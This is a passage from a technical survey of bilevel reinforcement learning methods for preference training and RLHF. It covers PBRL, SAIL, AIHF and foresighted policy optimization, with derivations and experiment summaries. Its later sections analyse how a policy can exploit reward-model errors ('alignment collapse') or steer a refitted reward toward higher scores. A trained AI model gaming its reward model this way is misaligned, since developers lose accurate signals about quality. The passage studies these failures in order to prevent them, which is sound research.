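The Bellman penalty needs a smaller constant. Let Q\*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The penalty measures, state by state, how much worse the policy's choice is than the best one under Q\*, with the regularizer included. In the two-choice example without a regularizer, if half of the episodes start at each choice, the penalty equals 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5(1 − q). The probabilities no longer multiply, because Q\* doesn't depend on the policy's later choices.

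With a regularizer of weight β > 0, the Bellman penalty p is strongly convex in the policy, so the squared distance to the best policy is at most p/β. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving away from the best policy lowers F by at most L√(p/β). At the minimum of the penalized objective, ρp cannot exceed this reduction, so ρ = L/√(βδ) is enough to keep p at or below δ. With C = L = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the sufficient ρ is 10,000 for the value penalty and about 316 for the Bellman penalty.

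The two penalties are identical for a language model that acts in one step. The calculation in the first section shows that both equal β KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r is the exact optimal policy for the reward. The smaller constant therefore works for either penalty.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

The advantage of the penalty lies in its gradient. For the value penalty,

∇_ν p = E_π\*[ Σ_h γ^h ∇r_ν ] − E_π[ Σ_h γ^h ∇r_ν ],

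where π\* is the best policy for the current reward. The derivative of π\* does not appear, because at a maximum a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on the return.

Each outer step of the PBRL algorithm first runs ordinary reinforcement learning to approximate π\*. The algorithm then compares the reward gradients along the behavior of π\* and π, and updates the reward parameters and π together in one step. Shen and colleagues prove that it takes on the order of ρ/ε outer steps for the average squared gradient of the penalized objective to fall to ε. The factor ρ appears because a larger penalty requires smaller steps. Each outer step needs about log(ρ²/ε) inner steps if the inner solver is policy mirror descent, which improves a policy through small regularized updates.

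If ρ grows as 1/√ε, the total is of order ε^−1.5, up to logarithms. Zheng, King and Lu (2026) list that rate for PBRL in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*. They note that the guarantee applies to the penalized problem and does not establish a stationary point of the original one.

In preference training, a finite ρ lets the policy give up reward to make its comparisons easier to predict. In the earlier example, people prefer A to B 90% of the time. If the reward is fixed at its true value and β = 1, the best-response policy writes A 90% of the time, while the penalized policy writes it 84% of the time with ρ = 1 and 89% with ρ = 10. Raising ρ removes this effect, but the outer loss still favors predictable pairs because PBRL minimizes the same loss as PARL.

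### Experiments with the penalty

Shen and colleagues tested PBRL on three Atari games. A program supplied the preferences by picking whichever of two 25-step segments scored more points. They trained the reward model on 576 pairs before policy training began, then added 16 pairs at each reward model update, keeping the latest 3,000. They compared PBRL with the 2017 alternating method of Christiano and colleagues and with an agent trained on the true score.

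In Shen and colleagues' learning curves, PBRL and the alternating method reached similar scores on *Seaquest*, though the alternating method was less stable. On *BeamRider* and *MsPacman*, PBRL scored higher than the alternating method and came close to the agent that had access to the true score.

They also found training very sensitive to the weight on the outer loss in the policy update. They started it at 0.001, equivalent to ρ = 1,000 in that update, and lowered it during training. They generally chose a weight that made the outer loss converge stably, so it is hard to know how well PBRL would perform on a new task without similar tuning.

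A separate experiment tested anticipation more directly in ten randomly generated games with 100 states, where a leader and a follower each chose among five actions per state. The leader earned more with PBRL than with a baseline in which each player followed only its own gradient, like the naive leader in the toy problem. The penalty constants were 2 for the value penalty and 7 for the Bellman penalty, far below what the bounds would require for a small shortfall.

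### Measuring the response with two policies

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, use the value penalty to approximate the original hypergradient. For each reward, their inner loop trains two policies. One maximizes V. The other maximizes V − F/ρ, so it accepts a slightly lower return in exchange for a lower outer loss. The outer gradient is

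∂F/∂ν + ρ (∂V/∂ν at the best policy − ∂V/∂ν at the adjusted policy),

with ∂F/∂ν also taken at the adjusted policy. The scaled difference replaces the response term.

In the toy problem at x = 0, the ordinary follower chooses y = 0, while a follower that weights the leader's loss by 1/ρ chooses y = 1/(1 + ρ). The formula then gives a gradient of −4ρ/(1 + ρ), which is −2 for ρ = 1, −3.6 for ρ = 9 and −3.96 for ρ = 99. It approaches the true hypergradient, −4, as ρ grows.

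A large ρ reduces this bias but magnifies the sampling noise in the difference. Saxena and colleagues use this tradeoff to explain how many samples the method needs. The squared bias is of order 1/ρ², and with B samples per batch the squared noise is of order ρ²/B. Reducing both to ε requires ρ² of order 1/ε and B of order 1/ε². The method needs about 1/ε outer steps, so it uses Õ(ε⁻³) samples in total, where Õ ignores logarithmic factors.

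This bound holds for continuous states and actions, unlike earlier bounds for bilevel reinforcement learning. It assumes that the adjusted policy's objective, which includes the outer loss, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. In preference training, the outer loss depends on people's comparisons of the adjusted policy's responses, so the method needs labels in both the inner and outer loops.

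Zheng and colleagues extend the penalty approach to an inner problem in which two players' policies compete, and their method again needs Õ(ε⁻³) samples. The penalty is the total the two players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current policy. Some methods that drop the Bradley–Terry score train policies through games of this kind.

### Differentiating the best policy

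Yang, Gao and Yuan, in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, add β times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. With finitely many actions, this is the same as a KL penalty toward a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, up to a constant. The best policy is then

π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s))/β), with V\*(s) = β log Σ_a exp(Q\*(s,a)/β).

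This is called a Boltzmann policy. It extends the closed form from the first section to many steps, with Q\* in place of the immediate reward. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇log π\*(a|s) = (∇Q\*(s,a) − ∇V\*(s))/β.

The gradient ∇Q\*(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients after taking action a in state s and following π\*. The gradient ∇V\*(s) is the same sum averaged over the first action. Both come from first derivatives of the reward along sampled behavior, so the response term no longer needs a Hessian. Yang, Gao and Yuan prove, without assuming convexity, that these gradients exist. Their proof uses the fact that V\* is the unique solution of a fixed-point equation.

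With one step, the formula reduces to (∇r(x,y) − E[∇r])/β, where E averages over responses from π\*. In the earlier two-response example, this avoids dividing one tiny estimate by another.

The proofs of Yang, Gao and Yuan cover only finite problems in which the policy is a table with an entry for every state and action. With exact gradients, their methods need on the order of 1/ε outer steps. The sample-based version needs Õ(ε^−1.5) steps and Õ(ε^−3.5) samples.

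Saxena and colleagues extend the approach to neural policies, which may not be able to represent the Boltzmann policy exactly. Their Approximate Hypergradient Optimization trains additional functions to predict the discounted sums of reward gradients, just as reinforcement learning usually trains a function to predict discounted rewards. The method doesn't multiply a difference between policies by a large ρ, so batches of order 1/ε are enough, and the total falls to Õ(ε⁻²) samples. However, the bound also includes errors from the limits of the policy network and of the function that estimates returns, which more samples do not remove.

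As defined, the additional functions output one number per reward parameter. Each reward network in the experiments had about 130,000 parameters, and a large reward model would have billions. A language model that acts in one step would not need these functions, because each sum is the gradient of one response's reward. An implementation could weight the sampled responses and compute the total in a single backward pass.

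Approximate Hypergradient Optimization earned more true reward than the method of Gaur and colleagues on simulated walking and running tasks, averaged over five seeds with 500 comparisons per run. Saxena and colleagues set the temperature, which corresponds to β, to 100, so the response term was multiplied by 0.01 in the gradient. They do not report a run without that term, so its contribution is unclear.

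### A single loop with shrinking entropy

These methods all solve the inner problem approximately before each outer step. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, instead update everything in one loop. Like Gaur and colleagues, they maintain an ordinary policy and an adjusted one. They also maintain a critic for each policy, which estimates its future return. They update the reward parameters in much smaller steps than the policies so that the policies can keep up.

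The entropy weight β also shrinks toward zero, because the goal is to solve the problem without the entropy term. Without that term, several policies may be equally good. Zeng and colleagues prove that the regularized solution approaches the one with the highest entropy, which breaks ties without favoring the leader or its opponent.

The schedule is very slow. After a million steps, β has fallen only by half, and the penalty constant has grown about eightfold. The guarantee requires Õ(ε⁻¹⁰) samples, so halving ε takes roughly 1,000 times as many. If β stays fixed and the aim is to solve the regularized problem, the guarantee requires Õ(ε⁻³) samples.

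The algorithm never computes the Hessian of the return, but both guarantees assume that this Hessian is invertible for every policy and every entropy weight, including zero. The assumption fails for the paper's policy table. Adding the same number to all of a state's entries leaves the policy unchanged, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. Removing the redundant entries would not make the assumption hold, because without entropy the return of the earlier two-response policy, σ(θ), has a second derivative of zero at θ = 0.

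The unregularized problem also has a less informative gradient. In a finite problem where one policy is strictly best, a small reward change leaves it best, so the response term is zero. A stationary point may therefore be one where the naive leader would also stop. Entropy can still help earlier in training by smoothing the policy's jumps at ties, so that the gradient reflects how larger reward changes would affect the policy.

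Zeng and colleagues tested the shrinking schedule on a 10 × 10 grid, where the leader placed a goal and the follower learned to reach it. The leader's loss favored a goal near the center and a follower that tended to move down and right. The grid was small enough to compute this loss exactly. The single-loop method reached a lower loss than versions with fixed entropy and converged faster than a nested-loop version. A leader that ignored the follower's response, a baseline missing from PARL's experiments, got stuck at a higher loss.

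They also trained a small language model to write happy tweets. Both it and the reward model were four-layer transformers, and a rule-based sentiment analyzer chose the more positive of two texts. The single-loop method produced more positive text than alternation, standard RLHF or a method that estimated the response by finite differences. The entropy weight was zero throughout, so this experiment did not test the shrinking schedule. The analyzer also always preferred the text with the higher score, without the disagreement that makes some human comparisons hard to predict.

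### Comparing the sample requirements

The newest paper, *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proves a sample complexity bound of Õ(ε⁻²) for a single-loop method that uses only first derivatives, with neural policies and a neural critic. This matches the rate of Saxena and colleagues without a nested loop.

In the table, ε is the target for the squared length of the outer gradient. The third column gives the approximate increase in samples when ε halves.

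| Method | Samples | Increase | Setting and main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | No bound; Õ(ρ/ε) outer steps | – | Finite states and actions; smooth objectives; accurate inner solver; gradient of the penalized problem |
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Õ(ε^−3.5) | 11 times | Finite states and actions; fixed entropy weight |
| Gaur and colleagues | Õ(ε⁻³) | 8 times | Continuous spaces; Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the inner objective combined with the outer loss |
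| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy | Õ(ε⁻³) | 8 times | Finite states and actions; the same kind of condition; invertible Hessian |
| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking entropy | Õ(ε⁻¹⁰) | 1,000 times | As above, with a condition that weakens as entropy shrinks |
| Saxena and colleagues | Õ(ε⁻²) | 4 times | Continuous spaces; Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for the inner objective alone; locally stable optimum; remaining network error |
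| *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Õ(ε⁻²) | 4 times | Neural policies and critic; single loop |

These rates leave out constants, which can depend heavily on β, the discount factor and the size of the problem. They also count a simulated step and a human comparison equally, although in preference training the comparison usually costs far more. A method with a better rate could therefore be more expensive if more of its samples need human labels.

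## Bilevel training of language models: SAIL and joint reward and policy learning

The methods in the previous section avoid second derivatives, but most of them still train a reward model alongside one or two policies. For a language model that answers in one step, the closed form reduces the two levels to one, as Shen and colleagues had pointed out. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this reduction and applies it to models with up to 8 billion parameters.

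### From two levels to one

Ding and colleagues add a KL penalty to PARL's inner problem. The outer problem is still to choose the reward that best predicts people's comparisons of the resulting policy's responses. They call this online alignment because the compared responses come from the policy being trained.

As in DPO, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) can stand in for the reward, because Z(x) cancels in the difference between two scores. Let

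h_θ = log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The outer loss then becomes

L(θ) = −E[ log σ(β h_θ) ], with both responses drawn from π_θ.

No inner problem remains, because π_θ is automatically the best policy for the reward it implies. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* makes the same substitution for ranked lists, where Z(x) cancels at every stage of the ranking.

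This is the DPO loss, except that changing θ in L(θ) also changes the pairs, which DPO normally takes from a fixed dataset.

Writing ℓ for the loss on one pair, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ] + E[ ℓ · (∇log π_θ(y_w|x) + ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)) ].

The first term is the DPO gradient on fresh samples. The second is PARL's response term in a form that takes much less computation. PARL changes the reward, so it must compute how the best policy responds, which requires an inverse Hessian. SAIL changes the policy directly, so it needs only the gradients of two log-probabilities, which a developer can add to an existing DPO program.

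### What the extra term rewards

Ding and colleagues describe the second term as encouraging exploration, because the loss is lowest when the policy generates clearly different responses. This is the same incentive toward easily predicted pairs described earlier for PARL. It remains after the inner problem is eliminated, because L(θ) is PARL's loss written in terms of the policy.

In the earlier two-answer example, where people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the outer loss with β = 1 was lowest when the policy wrote A only 75% of the time. A smaller β strengthens the effect. With β = 0.1, the true reward leads to a policy that almost never writes B, but L(θ) is lowest when the policy writes A 82% of the time, where the implied reward gap is about 0.15, compared with a true gap of 2.2.

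When β is this small, the strength of the preference hardly affects the loss-minimizing share of A, which is 79% if people prefer A 60% of the time and 82% if they prefer it 99% of the time. A pair that contains the same answer twice always has a loss of 0.693, so continuing to produce B for comparison lowers the average loss. DPO on fresh samples lacks the second term and would keep moving toward the true gap, although fewer and fewer pairs would contain both answers.

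Ding and colleagues multiplied the second term by a coefficient of 0.2 or 0.3 in their best runs and drew at most 40% of the training data from new sources, so the incentive was weaker there than in this example.

### Letting the policy label its own pairs

New responses normally have to be labeled, so Ding and colleagues use the policy to generate some of the labels instead of collecting them all. The implied reward gives a probability σ(β h_θ) that one response is preferred to the other, and the algorithm draws a label with that probability. These labels also depend on θ, which adds a third term to the gradient.

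Labels of this kind add no information about human preferences, which the policy still learns only from the original dataset. If the policy implies that A beats B 73% of the time and the algorithm draws labels at that rate, the ordinary DPO gradient averages to zero because the policy's predictions already match the label frequencies. The third term still pushes the gap up, whether or not A is the better answer, because a more confident policy produces labels that are easier to predict. Self-labeling therefore makes the policy more confident in the preferences it has already learned.

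### The 2024 experiments

Ding and colleagues tested three variants that mix new data with the original dataset. DDP keeps the dataset's responses but relabels some pairs using the policy. DPP uses responses and labels from the policy. DPR uses responses from the policy and labels from a separate reward model.

They first tuned each variant on Qwen1.5-0.5B (0.5 billion parameters), using 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Llama-3 (8 billion) on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with rated responses. GPT-4 judged whether each trained model's response beat the preferred response in the dataset. The table gives the win rates for the two larger models and the extra training time relative to DPO, measured on Qwen.

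| Method | New responses from | New labels from | Extra time | Phi-3 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | – | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| DDP | – | Policy | 12% | 40.9% | 36.4% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | 86% | 46.7% | 50.4% |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | 189% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

DPP had the highest win rate on both models without a separate reward model. On Qwen, however, its training became unstable when more than 30% of the data came from the policy or the coefficient on the added gradient exceeded 0.4. DDP did worse than DPO on Llama-3. On Qwen, it increased the average reward gap on held-out pairs by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the other two variants, but improved the win rate least. One would expect this from a method that mainly makes a policy more confident.

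The differences were smaller on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions graded out of ten. DPP raised the average score from 8.44 to 8.55 on Phi-3 and from 8.05 to 8.33 on Llama-3. DPR reached 8.61 on Llama-3 but fell slightly below DPO on Phi-3.

Ding and colleagues left out iterative DPO, which repeatedly samples and labels new responses, because it takes much longer to train. Their main comparison is therefore with DPO on fixed data. DPP and DPR differ from this baseline in both the data and the gradient, so fresh responses alone could account for much of their advantage.

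### Later results on SAIL

These models are several generations old, and later work found a smaller advantage for plain SAIL. In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on the same families of models, using GPT-4 to judge responses against the dataset's preferred ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SAIL had a win rate of 29% and DPO 26%. On UltraFeedback, the win rates for SAIL and DPO were 1% and 0% with Qwen, 15% and 11% with Phi-3, and 23% and 22% with Llama-3. All the percentages are whole numbers, which would be consistent with 100 test prompts; if so, a one-point lead is a single response.

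Win rates understate the Phi-3 result. The model trained with SAIL tied with the preferred response 60% of the time, and its average score was 0.15 points below that of the preferred responses. With DPO, it tied 15% of the time and scored 1.16 points below.

Wu and colleagues also studied when gradient steps are guaranteed to find SAIL's best solution. They assume that the policy's scores are linear in its parameters, as when a developer trains only a network's last layer. They prove that the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it has a single well-defined peak, as long as β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174. Given their bound on the size of the features, this keeps β h_θ below 0.35. The guarantee therefore covers only policies whose predicted preferences lie between 41% and 59%, which have learned very little. Gradient steps may still find the best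 solution outside this region, but the proof does not apply there.

To fix this, they add a second penalty, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). It averages over responses from the reference policy, so it grows quickly when the new policy stops producing responses that the reference policy often produces. With a large enough γ, the objective is strongly concave over the entire allowed parameter set, and the algorithm comes within ε of the best value using about 1/ε samples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

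The penalized version won 43% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback, it won 3% with Qwen, 30% with Phi-3 and 34% with Llama-3, but its average score on Phi-3 was lower than plain SAIL's. The guarantee applies to the penalized objective, and the penalty does not reduce the incentive toward mixed pairs. In the two-answer example, the penalty would pull the policy even closer to an equal split.

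### Learning one reward from demonstrations and comparisons

SAIL reduces the computation needed to solve the nested problem by removing the reward model. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward model and changes the outer-level objective.

In the usual sequence, developers use demonstrations, meaning examples of good responses, only to fine-tune the starting policy. They then fit the reward to comparisons alone. Li and colleagues fit one reward to both. With ν again standing for the reward parameters, their outer level chooses ν to maximize

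w E_demo[ log π_ν(y|x) ] + E_pairs[ log σ(r_ν(x,y_w) − r_ν(x,y_l)) ],

where w ≥ 0 is the weight on demonstrations and π_ν is the KL-regularized policy that is best for r_ν. They call the method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, or AIHF.

The second part depends on the reward alone. If w = 0, the two levels separate and the method becomes the usual one of fitting a reward and then training a policy. The problem is nested because the likelihood of the demonstrations depends on the policy that the reward produces.

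For one-step responses, the formula of Yang, Gao and Yuan from the previous section gives the gradient without a Hessian:

∇E_demo[ log π_ν ] = (E_demo[∇r_ν] − E_π[∇r_ν])/β.

A step in this direction raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's current responses. Li and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β, which w can absorb.

In each round, the algorithm first improves the policy under the current reward, for example with proximal policy optimization. It then samples a demonstration, a response from the policy, and a labeled pair, and uses them to update the reward. Li and colleagues prove that after K rounds, the average gap between the current policy and the best policy for its reward is of order 1/√K, and so is the average squared gradient of the outer objective.

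AIHF's outer data are fixed, so it avoids the tendency to favor easy comparisons that affects PARL and SAIL. However, an error in the reward can remain if neither dataset reveals it.

### Averaging the evidence or multiplying it

Li and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with two equally good responses. Suppose 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, and 10 comparisons happen to favor the first by 6 to 4. With β = 1, the usual sequence starts with an even policy and reweights it by the noisy reward, so the final policy produces the first response 60% of the time. AIHF pools the data, and its policy produces the first response 56/110, or 51%, of the time.

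AIHF and the usual sequence would give different results even without noise. Suppose that both datasets are large and both favor the first response 60% of the time. AIHF then produces the first response 60% of the time. The usual sequence multiplies odds of 1.5 from the demonstrations by odds of 1.5 from the comparisons, so it produces the first response 69% of the time. AIHF's result is right if demonstrations and comparisons are two measurements of the same target distribution. But if demonstrations are a starting point that the developer hopes to improve on, the developer may want the stronger shift.

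Li and colleagues tested AIHF on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations. They scored the results with a separate reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, AIHF scored 1.17, the usual sequence 0.71 and DPO 0.46. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19, 0.90 and 0.47, so AIHF's advantage over the usual sequence shrank with more comparisons.

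They also trained Mistral-7B on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Their hardware could not run proximal policy optimization at this size, so they used online DPO for the policy step. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, the reward model selected the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. AIHF averaged 64.8% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the starting model.

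A simpler variant, which adds the demonstration loss to DPO and has no inner problem, averaged 64.3% on the same benchmarks. That was with the best of three weights on demonstrations, and the other two gave 63.5% and 63.8%. Most of the gain over DPO at this size therefore came from adding demonstrations, not from the nesting. The evidence for the full method is stronger at 1 billion parameters, where the simpler variant scored 0.75 and 0.80.

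AIHF's reward model also improved, but unevenly. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, it was right 72.6% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on comparisons alone. Its accuracy was higher on reasoning (76.8% compared with 69.2%), nearly the same on safety, and slightly lower in both chat categories.

### When the policy cannot match the formula

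SAIL's substitution is exact only if the policy model can represent the best response to the reward. A flexible reward model and a flexible policy model can still fail to match, since the best policy for a simple reward may be complicated. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, DPO and the usual sequence of reward learning followed by policy optimization both recover the true best policy when their models can represent the true reward and that policy. The two methods can produce different policies when the policy model is too limited.

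Suppose three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 3, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(3θ). Raising θ favors C, the best response, but also favors B over A, even though A is better. If 98% of the comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs makes up 1%, DPO with unlimited data settles at θ = −0.8. The average reward falls from 1.33 under the reference policy to 0.83. A flexible reward model would learn all three rewards from the same comparisons, and policy training would then reach θ = 1.14, for an average reward of 2.67.

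*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that, in general, DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards that the policy class can imply, and that what counts as closest depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse a preference or lower the average reward, even if the reference policy covers all responses equally. The paper proposes AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables so that the fitted reward is not limited to those the policy class can imply.

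Fresh samples help in the three-response example because the starting policy produces every pair equally often, and SAIL's first step then raises θ. They do not always help, because the pairs that a restricted policy later produces depend on the same restriction.

A larger network also cannot fix every mismatch. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that when each response gets a single score, the preferences for two pairs among three responses determine the preference for the third pair. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C 99% of the time. If the real figure is 90%, no scores fit all three pairs.

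### When the labels are wrong

SAIL also assumes that the source of its labels, the preference oracle, reflects what people want. Labelers may favor longer answers, and a reward model may learn that bias. A policy that generates its own training pairs can then drift toward responses that exploit it.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the true preference probability for every pair differ from the observed one by up to u, and minimize SAIL's loss under the worst such error. (They write ρ for this radius.) The expected loss on a pair is linear in the preference probability, so the worst error is always the largest one allowed, in whichever direction hurts more. The losses for the two possible labels differ by β|h_θ|, which gives

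robust loss = SAIL loss + u β E|h_θ|.

If the policy implies a reward gap of 2.2 for a pair and u = 0.05, the penalty on that pair is 0.11. The formula holds for any policy with well-defined probability ratios, but the convergence guarantee, which requires Õ(ε⁻²) labels, covers only policies with linear scores and a finite set of responses.

The penalty discourages all confident preferences equally because the formula does not identify which ones are wrong. For a pair considered alone, moving away from the reference policy lowers the robust loss only if the observed preference exceeds 50% plus u. With u = 0.075, a 57% preference has no effect on the policy.

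Li, Gaur and Aggarwal tested the method on prompts with 12 fixed responses each. They trained a seven-parameter policy, using a frozen Qwen model only to supply candidate responses and reference probabilities. The observed labels favored an irrelevant stylistic feature whenever it conflicted with the true reward. With errors of up to 0.075, the robust method reduced the worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932 and beat SAIL on all ten random seeds.

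A policy identical to the reference policy gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is 0.6931 whatever the labels. The robust policy had almost returned to the reference policy, with an average |h_θ| of 0.0025, compared with 0.49 for SAIL. SAIL was also still close to the reference. With β = 0.1, its average implied reward gap was only 0.049, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 51%. The two-answer example above has a similar average |h_θ|, about 0.45, so SAIL's response term may already have been keeping the policy near the reference before the robustness penalty was added.

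An ordinary KL penalty, tuned on validation data, gave a worst-case loss of 0.6933, almost the same as the robust method. Choosing u is also hard because nobody knows how wrong the labels are. In this experiment, the worst-case criterion selected the full error radius of 0.075. A developer willing to lose at most 0.001 of average true reward would have needed a radius one-fortieth as large.

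## Who moves first: formulations in which the policy leads

In the formulations so far, the reward leads and the policy follows. When developers run RLHF in rounds and refit the reward model each time, the policy's behavior determines the data and the reward model adapts to it, so one can also treat the policy as the leader.

*STA-RLHF* (Makar-Limanov et al., 2024) introduced the order in which the policy leads to RLHF. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the *STA-RLHF* algorithm as a heuristic with nested gradient steps. It derives the exact gradient for a leading policy and uses it to explain how repeated refitting can go wrong.

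### What the order changes

In the earlier two-answer example with β = 1, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, but PARL's outer loss is lowest when the policy writes A only 75% of the time. When the policy leads, the reward model fits the true reward gap of 2.2 whatever mix of answers the policy writes, as long as labelers see both. The policy's behavior doesn't affect the reward, so it writes A 90% of the time.

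If the reward model is too simple to fit every answer at once, the scores it learns depend on which answers it is trained on, and a leading policy can raise its own score by influencing the fit. Whether that improves the answers depends on how the reward model learns.

### The missing term in the policy gradient

Gauthier and colleagues begin with a simplified case in which each response has a true utility U(x,y) and the reward model learns from it directly. The reward parameters ν minimize

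L(θ,ν) = E[ ℓ_ν(x,y) ] + Ω(ν), with ℓ_ν = ½(r_ν(x,y) − U(x,y))²,

where the responses come from π_θ and Ω is a regularizer. Let ν\*(θ) be the solution. The policy, as leader, maximizes

F(θ) = E[ r_ν\*(θ)(x,y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The parameters θ affect F by changing the responses and by changing the reward model that scores them. Ordinary policy-gradient methods count only the change in responses. The complete gradient adds

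(dν\*/dθ) · g, where g = E[∇_ν r_ν]

is the direction in which the reward parameters would have to move to raise the policy's average score fastest. Gauthier and colleagues call the added term the parameter-steering gradient.

Implicit differentiation gives dν\*/dθ, as it gave dθ\*/dν for PARL. The matrix to invert is now H, the second derivative of the reward model's loss, instead of the second derivative of the policy's return. Since θ enters L only through the probabilities of the responses, the steering gradient simplifies to

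E[ s(x,y) ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) ], with s(x,y) = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_ν ℓ_ν(x,y).

This has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with s in place of the reward, so a leading policy trains on an effective reward of r + s. The vector −H⁻¹∇ℓ, which statisticians call an influence function, measures how the fitted parameters would change if one response had slightly more weight in the training data. Multiplying it by g gives the resulting change in the policy's average score.

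For the squared error, ∇ℓ = (r − U)∇r, so

s = −(r − U) · gᵀH⁻¹∇r.

If the last factor is positive, the steering term penalizes responses that the reward model scores too high and favors those it scores too low. The factor is positive when raising the response's score would also raise the policy's average score, which is common but not guaranteed.

### How a policy that ignores refitting collapses

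Suppose the policy chooses only the length y of its answer, and the true quality is 4y − y², which peaks at 4 when y = 2. The reward model can only award w points per unit of length, so it cannot represent this peak. A small deduction of 0.05y² stands in for the KL penalty.

After each refit, the reward model matches the quality of the current answer, so w = 4 − y. A policy that treats w as fixed lengthens its answer while w exceeds the marginal cost, 0.1y. It settles at y = 3.64, where the quality is only 1.32. A leading policy also takes into account that each extra unit of length lowers w by one, which subtracts y from its gradient. The gradient becomes 4 − 2y − 0.1y, which is the derivative of true quality minus cost. The policy stops at y = 1.90, with a quality of 3.99.

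At y = 3.64, the reward model scores the policy's answer correctly but gets the slope wrong. It predicts that a longer answer would be better, when it would be much worse. Refitting the model to more answers of the same length does not reveal this error.

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model and refitting the reward model to the policy's responses does not fix the problem. They prove a version of this for linear reward models. Under their conditions, a policy trained without accounting for refitting moves in the direction the initial reward model favors and settles beyond the best point on that line. They describe refitting as reinforcing the errors, although in the length example it only fails to remove one. They also describe a variant in which refitting corrects an overrated region only after the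 policy has moved to another.

Anticipation works in the length example because the refitted score always equals the true quality of the policy's answer. With squared error, no regularizer, and a reward model that can shift all its scores by a constant, the best shift makes the average score over many responses equal the average true utility. Maximizing the average refitted score therefore maximizes average true utility, even if the reward model is wrong about individual responses.

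Comparisons do not give the same protection, because they leave the level of the scores undetermined. In the pairwise version of the theory, labelers compare each of the policy's responses with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference answer has 10 sentences and the reward model again awards w points per sentence. One policy writes 12 sentences and is truly 2 points better than the reference, so the refit gives w = 1 and a score of 12. Another writes 11 sentences and is truly 1.5 points better, so the refit gives w = 1.5 and a score of 16.5. A leading policy would choose the worse answer because it results in a larger w, which raises every score.

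Replacing the score in F with the lead over the reference answer would remove this incentive in the example, since the leads are 2 and 1.5. Gauthier and colleagues use the score itself, so their exact steering term can reward this kind of manipulation.

### Adding the term back

Foresighted policy optimization (FPO) adds γ times the steering term to the policy's reward, where γ sets its strength. Gauthier and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian by replacing it with the identity matrix. They also replace the average reward gradient g with the gradient for the response itself. For squared error, the result is the relaxed correction

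−(r − U) ‖∇_ν r‖²,

which always penalizes an overrated response. The pairwise version replaces r − U with the reward model's overconfidence, meaning its predicted chance that the response beats the reference answer minus the true chance. It also replaces the squared length with a product of two different gradients. That product can be negative, in which case the correction favors an overrated response.

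Both relaxed formulas require the true utility or true preference, which a developer does not have. The lookahead correction instead uses the reward model's latest update to estimate the model's error. If the update reduced a response's lead over the reference answer, the correction treats the response as overrated and penalizes it. In the language-model experiment, the estimated error had the correct sign for 92.7% of candidate responses.

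Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed correction on a ten-dimensional task in which true utility had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training moved toward the peak at first but never reached it, while FPO did. However, the relaxed correction contains the true utility U, so FPO could follow it directly and standard training could not. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how well FPO would work without that information.

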